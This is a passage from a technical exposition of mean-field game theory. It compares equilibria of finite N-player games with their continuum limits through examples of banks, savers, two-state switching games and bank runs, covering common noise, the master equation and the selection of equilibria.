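Banks borrow less eagerly in the closed-loop equilibrium than in the open-loop one, because they can leave part of the adjustment to other banks. With ten times as many banks, this difference is about a ninth as large. Both finite equilibria are further from the continuum than from each other, mainly because both contain the factor 1 − 1/N.

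A bank's expected cost in the closed-loop equilibrium is 0.610 with ten banks, 0.670 with 100 and 0.677 in the continuum. The cost is lower with fewer banks because a bank's own shock also moves the average, so the shock creates a smaller gap between the two.

Suppose all banks use the continuum's rule (q + η)(X̄ − Xⁱ) in the finite game. By deviating, one bank could save at most about 0.001 with ten banks and 0.00001 with 100, even if it can observe every other bank. The gain shrinks like 1/N², as it did for the sellers, because the cost of a small mistake is again quadratic in its size. If banks cannot observe X̄ and use its limiting value of 0 instead, the error in the average is of order 1/√N, so the possible gain is of order 1/N.

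The strategies converge faster than the reserves do. At time 1, the reserves of a bank in the closed-loop equilibrium and those of its copy in the continuum typically differ by 0.23 when N is 10 and by 0.07 when N is 100, while the standard deviation of the copy's reserves is 0.42. Nearly all of this difference comes from the random movement of X̄, which contributes order 1/N to the mean squared error, while the difference between the two strategies contributes only order 1/N².

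### Games without an explicit solution

Carmona and colleagues note that adding even one nonlinear term in X̄ makes it hopeless to compute an exact equilibrium. General theorems must then replace the formulas. In *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, Fischer (2014) assumes that the drifts are Lipschitz in the state and the distribution, but allows the slope of the costs to grow with distance, as it does for quadratic costs. Fischer proves that limits of approximate Nash equilibria, in which players respond only to their own starting values and shocks, solve the mean-field game if the limiting path of distributions is not random. This condition holds when the players' strategies are independent and identically distributed, but it can fail when there are several equilibria.

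The gap between open-loop and closed-loop strategies is also harder to bound in general. Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games*, compare the two in games with quadratic costs where players need not be alike and affect one another's costs but not movements. Let ε_N measure how far the matrices of the state costs are from those of a reference game in which a player's cost contains no products of different players' states. The mean squared difference between the two equilibria is at most a constant times N³ε_N². If ε_N is of order 1/N², this bound is of order 1/N.

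This theorem doesn't help with the banks because they are too strongly connected. With a = q = c = 0 their game has the form that Cohen and Jian study, but the squared gap (X̄ − Xⁱ)² contains N − 1 products of Xⁱ with other banks' reserves, each with a coefficient of order 1/N. Together these terms make ε_N of order 1/√N, and the bound grows like N². By the Riccati equations, the actual mean squared difference is of order 1/N². The bound is so loose because the theorem also covers games in which many small influences reinforce one another, while the banks affect each other only through a single average.

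### When players also affect each other through their controls

So far, the central bank's terms have not depended on the other banks' borrowing. Suppose it now charges a fee of ᾱ per unit borrowed, where ᾱ is the average borrowing rate of all N banks. If bank i would borrow at the rate sᵢ without the fee, its cost now includes ½(αⁱ)² − sᵢαⁱ + ᾱαⁱ. Setting the derivative to zero gives αⁱ(1 + 1/N) + ᾱ = sᵢ, and averaging over the banks gives ᾱ = s̄/(2 + 1/N), where s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. For s̄ = 1, this is N/(2N + 1), the same as the sellers' equilibrium output. However, the banks must solve this fixed-point problem at every moment as their reserves change.

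In such games the population distribution must cover states and controls jointly. Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, prove that the mean-field equilibrium exists and is unique, and that open-loop equilibria of the finite games approach it at the rate

(1/N) Σᵢ E[ maxₜ |Xⁱ − Yⁱ|² ] ≤ C/N,

where E denotes the expected value and Yⁱ is again a copy with the same noise, now following the mean-field equilibrium. The squared error in the controls, added up over time, has the same bound. Players may even control the size of their own noise. The proof extends the comparison with copies to a pair of equations, one forward for the state and one backward for the marginal cost of changing it.

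This rate requires the coefficients of these equations to be twice differentiable in the distribution, with bounded derivatives. A player's own control and the distribution of everyone's controls must also enter the costs in separate terms, which excludes the fee ᾱα. In *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*, Jackson and Mészáros (2025) prove convergence for both open-loop and closed-loop equilibria without requiring this separation, but they limit how fast costs can change with the distribution. *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems with pairwise interaction* (2025) gives their rate as N^(−2/d) when states have d > 4 dimensions.

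*Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (Lam and Mészáros, 2026) studies players who respond only to the date and their own state. If the starting values come from one distribution without too many extreme values, the average squared error in states and controls is at most of order N^(−1/2) in up to three dimensions and N^(−2/d) in more than four. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes 32 times as many players, compared with twice as many at the rate 1/N. The rates are slower because costs can depend on the whole distribution without the extra smoothness, and a sample fills a high-dimensional space slowly. The banks would avoid these slower rates in any number of dimensions, since only the mean of the distribution affects them and the squared error of a mean is of order 1/N.

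All three convergence theorems replace the monotonicity condition of the earlier sections with a version of *displacement monotonicity*. This condition pairs each member of one population with a member of another, and multiplies the difference between their states by the difference between their marginal costs. Roughly, the average product must be nonnegative for every pairing. The banks' cost (ε/2)(X̄ − Xⁱ)² violates the earlier condition because it makes staying near the average attractive when the others are there. It still satisfies the new condition, since the average product is ε times the variance of the paired differences, which is never negative.

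Bayraktar and Horikawa require a stricter version of this condition, in which the average product is at least a positive multiple of the mean squared difference between the states. The bank model does not satisfy it, because shifting every bank's log reserve by the same amount leaves the gaps and marginal costs unchanged. The error in the bank model is still of order 1/N, so the stricter condition is sufficient but not necessary for that rate.

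## Savers with independent incomes: can there be a continuum of separate players?

In the continuum games so far, one representative player faced a population distribution. Many economic models instead describe the continuum as a set of separate people, one for each point of the interval [0, 1]. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari, 1993) studies a growth model with many people whose earnings fluctuate and who cannot insure against the fluctuations. They save as a precaution, which raises the economy's saving rate by less than three percentage points for plausible parameters. The model has no economy-wide shocks, and the individual fluctuations are supposed to cancel out exactly, so people can plan for a constant wage and interest rate.

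In the simplest version, each person i in [0, 1] independently draws an income Xᵢ of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and average income is assumed to be 1 with certainty. Robert Lucas wrote in 1980 that "with a continuum of agents, there is no aggregative uncertainty". *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables* (Hammond, 2023) quotes this line as typical of the field.

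### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

The average income of N people has a standard deviation of 1/√N. By the law of large numbers, the average over the first N people in an infinite sequence approaches 1 as N grows. A sequence contains only countably many of the people in [0, 1], and the set of these people has length 0.

The average over everybody is an integral, equal to twice the length of the set of people with high incomes. The integral exists only if this set is measurable, meaning that it has a length. Intervals are measurable, and so is any set built from them in countably many steps, but independent draws need not produce a measurable set.

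*The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables* (Judd, 1985) showed that the usual probability model does not define the probability that the set of high-income people has a length. In that model, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, every event depends on the incomes of only countably many people.

1. Suppose an event E contains all of M, and let C be the countable group on whose incomes E depends. Take any outcome and change the income of everybody outside C to 0. The high-income people now all belong to C, so their set has length 0 and the new outcome is in M, and therefore in E. Since nobody in C has a different income from before, the original outcome is in E too. E thus contains every outcome and has probability 1.
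2. Suppose instead that E lies inside M. If E contained any outcome, we could change incomes outside C so that the high-income set had no length. The new outcome would still be in E but not in M, which is a contradiction. E is therefore empty and has probability 0.

The model therefore does not assign M a probability. Alós-Ferrer (1998), in *Individual Randomness in Economic Models with a Continuum of Agents*, states that M has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. Many authors say that the map from person to income is almost surely not measurable, which is slightly too strong for this model. Hammond offers a proof of the stronger claim, but it compares the incomes in all outcomes with one fixed step function, whereas the definition of the integral allows a different one for each outcome.

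We can enlarge the model by adding the event "average income is 1" and giving it probability 1. But step 1 works equally well if we give the people outside C incomes that average 0.3, so we could just as consistently give probability 1 to an average income of 0.3, even though each person's expected income is 1.

### Every interval at once

Feldman and Gilles (1985), in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty*, found a further obstacle. Economists want average income to be 1 in every interval of people as well as in the whole population, because any sizeable group could form an insurance pool. Green (2019), in *Individual-Level Randomness in a Nonatomic Population*, explains that this assumption is needed to show that equal sharing is the only arrangement no group would want to leave.

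Suppose that in some outcome the average income is 1 on every interval. For almost every person, the average over shrinking intervals around them approaches their own income, by a theorem of Henri Lebesgue. Almost everyone would then have an income of exactly 1, which is impossible because incomes can only be 0 or 2.

Requiring income to be a jointly measurable function of the person and the outcome doesn't avoid the problem. The variance of average income in an interval would then be the average covariance over all pairs of its members. Different people have covariance 0, and the pairs that match a person with themselves have area 0, so the variance would be 0. Average income would be certain in every interval, and by the same argument almost nobody would face any risk. Independent risks, ordinary length on [0, 1] and an exact law for every interval therefore can't all hold together.

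### A distribution instead of people

The simplest approach is to describe the population by a distribution m instead of modelling separate people. "Half the population has a high income" then means only that m gives probability 1/2 to an income of 2. A representative saver draws from m and takes as given the wage and interest rate that m implies. Vasiliadis treats Aiyagari's model this way, as a mean-field game.

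This keeps everything the lifted model needs. The model's payoffs and equilibria involve only distributions, and the theorems that compare it with a finite game apply the ordinary law of large numbers to N players, without using the set of people with high incomes.

Alós-Ferrer objects that in a model with several dates this set must be measurable, because otherwise the next date is undefined. That is true if the model tracks sets of people, but the epidemic's population update operator computes tomorrow's distribution directly from today's. With this approach, we can no longer say which people belong to an insurance pool or who trades with whom.

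Alós-Ferrer's own solution keeps separate people but gives up the full independence of their incomes. For example, the people could be spread evenly around a circle of length 1. A pointer is spun, and everybody in the half-circle that starts at the pointer gets an income of 2. Each person has a high income with probability 1/2, and exactly half of the population always has one. But close neighbours almost always have the same income, so they can hardly insure each other.

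### A weaker average

Uhlig (1996), in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, keeps people with independent incomes on the ordinary interval [0, 1] but redefines their average income. If we divide the interval into n equal pieces and average the incomes of one person from each, the result has mean 1 and variance 1/n, so its mean squared distance from 1 tends to 0 as n grows. Uhlig defines the population average as the limit in this sense, which is 1. The limit also exists on every subinterval, and the proof only requires calculating a variance.

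However, this average does not describe any particular outcome, and the set of people with high incomes may still have no well-defined length. Hammond's version averages over people drawn at random from [0, 1]. It converges with probability 1 and does not need a finite variance, but it doesn't make the set measurable either.

Uhlig also warns that the continuum can behave differently from every finite economy. Suppose incomes are 2 or 3, each person knows only their own, and everyone knows the average. Under an insurance contract, people report their incomes. If the average report matches the known average, the contract evens out the reported incomes. Otherwise, everybody pays a penalty slightly above 1, and the money is destroyed. In a group of n people, a single lie changes the average report by 1/n and triggers the penalty, so honesty is an equilibrium. In the continuum, a single lie doesn't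 change the average, so everybody with an income of 3 would rather report 2.

The problem here is that the penalty in the payoff jumps at the slightest mismatch. As a result, one player's influence does not fade as n grows, and the payoff has no continuous extension that could be used for large groups. If the contract allowed mismatches of up to 0.001, a single liar would go unpunished in any group of more than 1,000 people, just as in the continuum.

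### A larger space of players

Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, keeps separate people, independent risks and an ordinary integral, but enlarges the probability space. A *Fubini extension* adds events that involve people and outcomes jointly, while ensuring that averaging over people and then outcomes still gives the same result as the reverse order. The average income therefore cannot be 0.3 with certainty, because each person's income averages 1 over outcomes.

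In a Fubini extension, suppose that almost every person's income is independent of almost every other person's. Then for any group of positive size, the distribution of realised incomes equals the average of its members' individual distributions, with probability 1. This is the *exact law of large numbers*. Conversely, if the law holds for every such group, incomes are independent in this sense.

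Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that the players can be the points of [0, 1] if length is defined for more sets than usual. The set of people with high incomes can then be one of the new sets and contain half of every interval. This does not contradict Feldman and Gilles, because Lebesgue's theorem about small intervals applies only to sets whose length is defined in the ordinary sense. In a Fubini extension, the map from person to income is almost surely not measurable in the ordinary sense.

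This approach requires a space of players that is hard to picture. Sun and Zhang's construction relies on transfinite induction, and Hammond points out that ordinary calculus no longer applies to the enlarged integral. Green, who built an earlier space with similar properties, argues that as names for idealised traders, points of an abstract space are no less realistic than numbers between 0 and 1.

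Al-Najjar (2004), in *Aggregation and the law of large numbers in large economies*, uses countably many people instead, as Feldman and Gilles had suggested. Each person has weight 0 and the whole population has weight 1, so weights no longer add up over infinitely many people. However, the law of large numbers holds on all subintervals.

These spaces are useful when a model refers to particular players or groups. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (2016) and *A Mean Field Competition* (2017) use Sun's exact law to give each player in a continuum independent randomness. An analyst who only wants to lift a finite symmetric game does not need this law.

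### A boom or a slump

Now suppose that a coin toss decides between a boom and a slump before people draw their incomes. The probability of a high income is 3/4 in a boom and 1/4 in a slump, and given the state of the economy the draws are independent. Each person still has a high income with probability 1/2. But the variance of the share of N people with high incomes is now

1/16 + 3/(16N).

The second term disappears as N grows, while the first remains. With a million people, the share is almost always very close to either 3/4 or 1/4. The coin toss is a *common shock*, which does not average out, however many players there are. The population distribution in the continuum is therefore random, and it plays the same role as the random distribution p in the Hewitt–Savage theorem.

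To see what this does to a game, suppose that a person with a high income chooses an amount s to save and earns

s(1 − S) − s²/2,

where S is average saving in the whole population, including the people with low incomes, who cannot save. As in the sellers' market, the best choice in the continuum is s = 1 − S. If a share q of the population has high incomes and they all save s, then S = qs, so s = 1/(1 + q) in equilibrium.

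If people know the state of the economy, they each save 4/7 in a boom and 4/5 in a slump. A continuum game that used only the overall distribution, with q = 1/2, would give 2/3 in both. In a large group where everybody saves 2/3, the return 1 − S is 1/2 in a boom and 5/6 in a slump. In either state, a high-income person could gain about 0.014 by saving the right amount, however large the group is. But if 100 people each save 4/7 in a boom, one of them could gain only 0.000025.

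The overall distribution is wrong even if nobody can observe the state of the economy. A high income is itself evidence of a boom, and raises its probability from 1/2 to 3/4. A person with a high income therefore expects the share q to be

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8,

and in equilibrium saves 1/(1 + 5/8) = 8/13, or about 0.615, not 2/3. The representative player's own state carries information about the population, which cannot happen when the population distribution is certain.

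Separate players are possible here too. Qiao, Sun and Zhang (2014), in *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies*, prove that in a Fubini extension the realised distribution equals the average of the individual distributions given the shock. Sun had already covered shocks with finitely or countably many outcomes, such as the coin toss, and their result allows any number of outcomes.

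### Equilibrium given the shock

With a common shock, an equilibrium must specify a distribution for each outcome of the shock, which for the savers means one for the boom and one for the slump. The representative player's strategy must be optimal given what the player knows about the shock, and it must produce the specified distribution in each outcome. This is still a fixed-point problem, but the unknown is a function from outcomes of the shock to distributions.

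The unknown grows quickly when shocks arrive over time. With one coin toss per round, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 rounds, each with its own distribution. If the common shock is a Brownian noise B, as in continuous-time models, the condition is

μₜ = distribution of Xₜ given the path of B up to time t,

where Xₜ is the state of the representative player, who responds optimally to the random path μ without knowing its future. Delarue (2022), in *Mean-Field Games*, explains that in the limit the players are independent only conditional on B. The equation for the player's future cost gains an extra unknown term, because the cost now changes with each new shock.

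The change doesn't alter the borrowing rule of the banks in the previous section, provided that each bank uses the mean given the shock. If a common shock moves all log reserves by the same amount, it moves their mean by that amount too, so every bank's gap from the mean stays the same. A bank that used the constant overall mean would misjudge its gap, however many banks there were.

Existence is generally harder to prove with a common shock than without one. If the shock has finitely many outcomes, Kakutani's theorem still works because the unknown is a finite list of distributions. If the shock is Brownian noise B, the usual proof replaces the noise with finitely many outcomes, finds an equilibrium, and then refines the approximation. In the limit, the population path μ may depend on randomness that is not in B. Such a limit is a *weak equilibrium*, in which μₜ is the distribution of Xₜ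 given the paths of both B and μ. *Mean field games with common noise* (2014) defines a *strong equilibrium* as one in which B alone determines μ.

Strong equilibria exist under further assumptions. Delarue's lecture proves this for games that satisfy the monotonicity condition and have smooth costs. The proof starts with costs that do not depend on the population and increases the dependence in small steps, showing at each step that exactly one equilibrium still exists. *Mean field games with common noise via Malliavin calculus* (2024) proves existence for games in which players respond to the distribution conditional on only the current value of the noise, not its whole path.

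Weak equilibria are nevertheless the right concept for comparison with finite games. *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021) proves that every limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria of the finite games is a weak equilibrium. Conversely, every weak equilibrium is such a limit if the players in the finite games may respond to an additional signal that they all observe. According to *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games* (2014), the population distribution in a weak equilibrium can be random even without a common shock.

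## Two options and several equilibria: which outcomes of the continuum game are limits

Suppose N players each choose between options A and B. A player gets 1/N from choosing A and 0 from choosing B, whatever the others do. Everybody prefers A, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all to choose it. As N grows, the payoff of A converges uniformly to 0. In the continuum game, both options give a payoff of 0, so every population distribution is an equilibrium.

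Only one of these equilibria, "everyone chooses A", is a limit of finite equilibria. If B gave a payoff of 1/N and A gave 0, the continuum game would be the same, but the limit would be "everyone chooses B". If A gave (0.3 − q)/N, where q is the share of the other players choosing A, and B gave 0, about 30% of the players would choose A in every equilibrium. We therefore cannot tell from the continuum game alone which of its equilibria the finite games approach, because that depends on payoff differences of order 1/N, which vanish in the limit.

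### Approximation and convergence

Both theorems about one-round games from the sellers' market hold in this example. Every equilibrium of the continuum game is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game, because no player can gain more than 1/N by switching. The equilibria of the finite game converge to an equilibrium of the continuum game.

Not every continuum equilibrium is close to an exact equilibrium of a large finite game. When everyone chooses B, each player could gain only 1/N by deviating, yet all of them are doing the opposite of what they do in the exact equilibrium. A small gain from deviating therefore does not bound the distance to an exact equilibrium.

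The same thing happens in games where the outcomes differ greatly and the stakes do not shrink, so the vanishing stakes in this example are not a reason to dismiss it.

### Two states and up to three equilibria

*On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) studies players who are each in state 1 or state −1 between time 0 and time T. Each player chooses a switching rate a, switching with probability a·dt in a short time dt, and tries to minimize the integral of a²/2 over time minus mx. Here x is the player's state at time T, and m is the mean of the other players' states at that time, which equals the share in state 1 minus the share in state −1. The mx term rewards players for ending up with the majority, which violates the monotonicity condition.

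In the continuum, let M be the mean at time T, and let z(t) be how much more a player in state −1 expects to pay than a player in state 1. If M is positive, players in state −1 switch at the rate z and nobody leaves state 1. The best switching rates give

dz/dt = z²/2 with z(T) = 2M, so z(t) = 2M / (1 + M(T − t)).

The difference is smaller early on, because a player in the worse state still has time to leave it. Switching at these rates shrinks the share in state −1 by a factor of (1 + MT)² between time 0 and time T. If the population starts with mean m₀, M must therefore satisfy

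(1 − M)(1 + MT)² = 1 − m₀ if M ≥ 0, and (1 − |M|)(1 + |M|T)² = 1 + m₀ if M ≤ 0.

Each solution M is one mean-field equilibrium. The table lists the solutions when 60% of the population starts in state 1, so m₀ = 0.2.

| Time available, T | Share in state 1 at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 92%, 45% or 14% |
| 2 | 95%, 47% or 8% |

The number of equilibria rises from one to three when T passes about 1.02. For an evenly split population this happens at T = 1/2, and when T exceeds 2 there are three equilibria from every starting point. In the equilibrium where the majority's share falls from 60% to 8%, its members accept a penalty to leave it because each expects the others to leave too.

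### The finite group follows its majority

Now suppose each of N players sees the states of all the others and adjusts their own switching rate accordingly. Cecchin and colleagues show that this finite game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for every N. In this equilibrium, a player who is in the same state as at least half of the others never switches.

The proof works backwards from time T, when it is better to be in the majority, and better still if the majority is larger. These two advantages shrink at most exponentially as we go back in time, so neither reaches zero. A player in the majority therefore never has a reason to leave.

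The majority can then only grow, which rules out two of the three continuum equilibria for T = 2. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite equilibria converge to the remaining one, in which the majority ends at 95%. The players' expected costs are within C/N of their limits. Their paths are on average within C/√N of the paths of independent copies that follow the continuum equilibrium, and most of that error is sampling noise.

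The constant C grows without bound as the starting point approaches an even split. This is expected because a small group may start with its majority on the other side. If each player starts in state 1 with probability 60%, the probability that fewer than half do is 17% for ten players and 1.7% for 100. When that happens, the whole group heads for state −1.

For an exactly even start, Cecchin and colleagues have simulations but no proof. In the simulations the population moves toward one side or the other, each with probability 1/2, and for T = 2 it would end with 93% on that side. The continuum game also has an equilibrium in which the population stays evenly split, but the simulated groups do not approach it.

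The equilibria that the finite game rules out are still approximate equilibria of it. All three are exact Nash equilibria for every N if players can see only the date and their own state, and their starting states are independent draws. The others' final mean is then independent of a player's own state, and the final cost is linear in that mean, so each player's expected cost is the same as in the continuum. A player who could secretly observe everyone else would gain at most 2T/(N − 1), or 0.04 for 101 players and T = 2. The 8% equilibrium is ruled out because all players can see the majority and respond to it.

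### The master equation

When players respond to the whole population, the unknown is again a value function of time, the player's own state and the population distribution, as in the work of Höfer and colleagues. Population lifting turns the equilibrium costs of N players into such a function, v_N(t, x, m). But v_N is known only through the equilibrium, and it changes with N.

Its natural limit is a function U(t, x, m) defined for all population distributions m. Lasry and Lions proposed an equation for it, the *master equation*. For the two-state game, where the mean m describes the whole distribution, it is

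−∂U/∂t = min over a ≥ 0 of { a²/2 + a·[U(t, −x, m) − U(t, x, m)] } + (Z − m|Z|)·∂U/∂m,

with U(T, x, m) = −mx and Z = U(t, −1, m) − U(t, 1, m). The minimum is the player's own choice of switching rate. The last term is the effect of everybody else's choices: they move to the better state at the rate |Z|, so the mean changes at the rate Z − m|Z|. The banks' game needed one equation for a bank's costs and another for the population's path. Here a single equation covers both, because U also determines how the population will move from any starting point.

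Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, use it to prove convergence for players whose states follow Brownian noise, possibly with a common shock. They start from the limit because a compactness argument like the one behind Lions's theorem would have required a bound on the slopes of v_N that held for all N, and nobody had one.

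The proof starts by inserting the master equation's solution U(t, xᵢ, m) into the equations for the N-player equilibrium, where m is the empirical distribution of the other players. Each player changes m by only about 1/N. If U is smooth, a Taylor expansion shows that these N small effects add up to the derivative in the master equation, with an error of order 1/N, so U almost solves the N-player equations.

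They then compare U with the true costs along the players' equilibrium paths, using an argument like the one for the banks and their copies. The difference grows at most exponentially from an error of order 1/N, so it stays below C/N on average over the players. The strategies depend on how costs change with a player's own state, so they are close too, and so are the paths. In d dimensions, the bound on the distance between a player's path and that of its copy is C·N^(−1/(d+8)). Even for d = 1, halving this bound takes 512 times as many players.

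This part of the proof does not need the monotonicity condition, which Cardaliaguet and colleagues use only to show that a smooth U exists. They note that a short enough time horizon would also guarantee this.

### When the master equation has no smooth solution

The usual way to construct U is to start the continuum game at time t from the distribution m, find the equilibrium, and record the expected cost of a player in state x. This requires exactly one equilibrium for every t and m. With three equilibria, there are three candidates for U.

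In the two-state game, the smooth solution breaks down when the time remaining, s, reaches 1/2. Near an even split, the condition for the final mean reduces to M ≈ m/(1 − 2s), and Z is about 2M, so the slope of Z at m = 0 is 2/(1 − 2s). This slope becomes infinite at s = 1/2, exactly when the extra equilibria appear. With more time remaining, Z jumps at the even split, for example from −0.63 to 0.63 when s = 2. One player who changes which state has the majority then changes everybody's incentives by an amount that does not shrink with N, so the Taylor expansion fails.

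The equation still has solutions in a weaker sense that permits jumps, but there are several. A standard criterion for equations of this class, which is known from fluid flow, where the jumps represent shock waves, selects one *entropy solution*. Here, that solution jumps only at the even split. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite game's costs converge to it everywhere except at that jump. Their proof uses the fact that the solution is smooth on either side of the jump and that a majority never shrinks, which keeps the group from crossing it. The proof does not use the entropy criterion.

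One can also use entropy solutions to choose among equilibria in games where no such convergence result exists. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) does this for another simple class of games, for almost every population that starts at finitely many points. The chosen equilibrium can be interpreted as the one that remains as a small noise tends to zero. It is not clear whether the N-player equilibria also converge to it.

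### A bank run

The two-state game has one equilibrium for every finite N. Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, study a game in which the finite version also has several. Each of n clients of a bank receives a private signal Y about how likely the bank is to fail, and sees how many others have withdrawn their savings. A client withdraws as soon as

Y + c·(share of others who have withdrawn) ≥ r,

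where r is the interest rate and c measures how much withdrawals weaken the bank. If F is the distribution function of the signals at a given time, the share u who have withdrawn in the continuum must solve u = 1 − F(r − cu).

Whether a solution is a limit of finite equilibria depends on how many more clients leave when one does. One withdrawal raises the left side of everyone else's condition by c/n, which pushes an average of α = c·f(r − cu) of them over the threshold, where f is the density of the signals. Nutz and colleagues prove that a solution is a limit of n-player equilibria if α is below 1 and is not if α is above 1. At α = 1, either can happen. In a game with changing signals, these inequalities must hold over suitable sets of times.

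In their example, c and r are 1, and the signals have a tent-shaped density between 0 and 1 with its peak of 2 at 1/2. The continuum has equilibria in which nobody withdraws, half of the clients do, or all do. At the equilibrium in the middle α is 2, because many clients have signals close to 1/2, and they tend to stay or leave together. In simulations with 10,000 clients, only about 12.5% of the samples of signals permitted any equilibrium near one half. The average number of such equilibria per sample tends to

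e^(−α)/(α − 1) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135,

so the probability that there is one stays below 13.5% however large n is. The other two equilibria are both limits. Convergence thus eliminates the half-hearted bank run, but does not determine whether there will be a full one.

A variant shows how a random outcome can arise without a common shock. Suppose each client's signal is 2 or 1/2 with equal probability. Clients with the signal 2 always leave. The others leave only if at least half of all clients, not counting themselves, have left. In the continuum, exactly half have the high signal, and there is an equilibrium in which only they leave. In a large finite group, the probability that fewer than half have the high signal is close to 1/2. When that happens, the rest can stay. Otherwise, everyone must leave. The finite equilibria with the fewest withdrawals therefore converge to a random outcome in which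 either half of the clients leave or all of them do, each with probability 1/2. No sequence of exact equilibria converges to the outcome in which half leave with certainty.

"Only clients with the high signal leave" is nevertheless an approximate equilibrium for large n. Nutz and colleagues question whether equilibria that are not limits describe large groups well. I would make the narrower claim that such an equilibrium can describe a large group whose members ignore small gains, but not one whose members respond exactly to what they see.

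### Limits when there are several equilibria

Other theorems restrict what the limits can be without determining which equilibrium the finite games select. These theorems differ in what the players can respond to.

Fischer's theorem, mentioned after the banks' game, requires a non-random limiting path. The proof is by contradiction. If some strategy did better than the limit, one of the N players could adopt it. One player hardly affects the population, so that player would also gain in the finite game, which contradicts the equilibrium there. Fischer notes that the conclusion is false in general when the limiting path is random. *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games* removes the restriction by accepting weak equilibria, in which players respond to a random population path without knowing its future. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria*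 (Lacker, 2018) extends this to players who respond to everyone's current state. Before that, convergence for such players was known only when the equilibrium was unique and the master equation had a smooth enough solution.

| Result | What players respond to | Limits of finite equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer | Own starting value and shocks | Ordinary mean-field equilibria, if the limiting path is not random |
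| *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games* | Everyone's starting values and shocks | Weak equilibria |
| Lacker | Everyone's current states | Weak equilibria |
| Cardaliaguet and colleagues | Everyone's current states | The unique equilibrium, with a rate, if U is smooth |
| Cecchin and colleagues | Everyone's current states | One of up to three equilibria, unless the start is even |

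The two-state game shows that a weak equilibrium need not be a random choice between ordinary equilibria. Let T be 2, and suppose the population is evenly split until time 1. A public coin toss then decides which state the population moves towards, and it ends with 81% in that state. Before time 1 both states look equally good, so nobody has a reason to switch. But "stay even until time 1, then move to state 1" is not an equilibrium, because players who knew the direction in advance would start switching earlier.

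Convergence can also fail when the continuum game has only one equilibrium. Cecchin and colleagues mention two examples with finitely many actions in which the finite games have several equilibria. One sequence of these equilibria converges to the mean-field equilibrium and another does not. Lacker's theorem does not cover these examples because it concerns players whose states are driven by Brownian noise.

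### Limits that minimise a common cost

In the two-state game, the selected equilibrium has another description. Suppose a planner chose everyone's switching rates to minimise the average switching cost minus M²/2. All three mean-field equilibria satisfy the first-order conditions for this problem, and at each of them the planner's cost is

M²(T − 1/2 − T|M|).

For T = 2 and a 60% start, this is −0.238 for the equilibrium that ends at 95%, −0.111 for the one that ends at 8%, and 0.006 for the one that ends at 47%. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the finite game selects the planner's minimum whenever it is unique, as it is for every start except 50%.

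*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) extends this to a class of games in any number of dimensions. Each player controls the drift of their own state, with a quadratic penalty on the control, and is also penalized for the squared distance between their state and a target that depends on the mean of all N states. Strategies depend on every player's starting value and shocks. If individual noise is present and N is large enough, the finite game has exactly one equilibrium.

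The proof averages the N players' optimality conditions. Because the costs are quadratic in a player's own state and control, the averaged conditions involve only the mean state and the mean control. These are the optimality conditions of a single planner who steers the mean, subject to noise of size σ/√N and a cost correction of order 1/N. Both disappear as N grows, so every limit of the finite equilibria's means minimises the cost of a planner without noise. This rules out mean-field equilibria that satisfy only the first-order conditions. For almost every starting mean, the minimiser is unique and the whole sequence converges to it.

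For example, let players start with mean 0 and move for one unit of time, with individual noise. At the end, each pays half the squared distance between their state and the target 4m/√(1 + m²), where m is the final mean. In a mean-field equilibrium the mean covers half the distance to the target, because moving is costly too. This gives three equilibria, at m = 0 and m = ±√3. The planner's cost for moving the mean to m is

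m² − 4√(1 + m²),

which is −4 at 0 and −5 at ±√3. The equilibrium at 0 is therefore not a limit. If the starting states are distributed symmetrically around 0, the mean ends near √3 or −√3 with probability 1/2 each. In the corresponding game in several dimensions, it ends up in a uniformly random direction. If the starting mean is 0.1 instead, the planner has a single best path, and the mean converges to about 1.80 with certainty.

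The planner's cost differs from the players' own costs. At m = ±√3, each player's cost is 3 higher than at m = 0, with half of the increase coming from moving and half from missing the target. The large finite group thus ends up in one of the two equilibria that are worse for everybody. Cecchin and colleagues report a similar result by François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom for a related game, where the selected equilibria also differ from the one with the lowest cost for the representative player.

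Cecchin and Dianetti describe a natural conjecture that limits of Nash equilibria minimise the planner's cost in all games of this potential type. Before their work, it had been shown only for the two-state game and the game that Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom studied. Their proof relies on the quadratic costs and on players interacting only through the mean, so the conjecture remains open for games in which the rest of the distribution matters.
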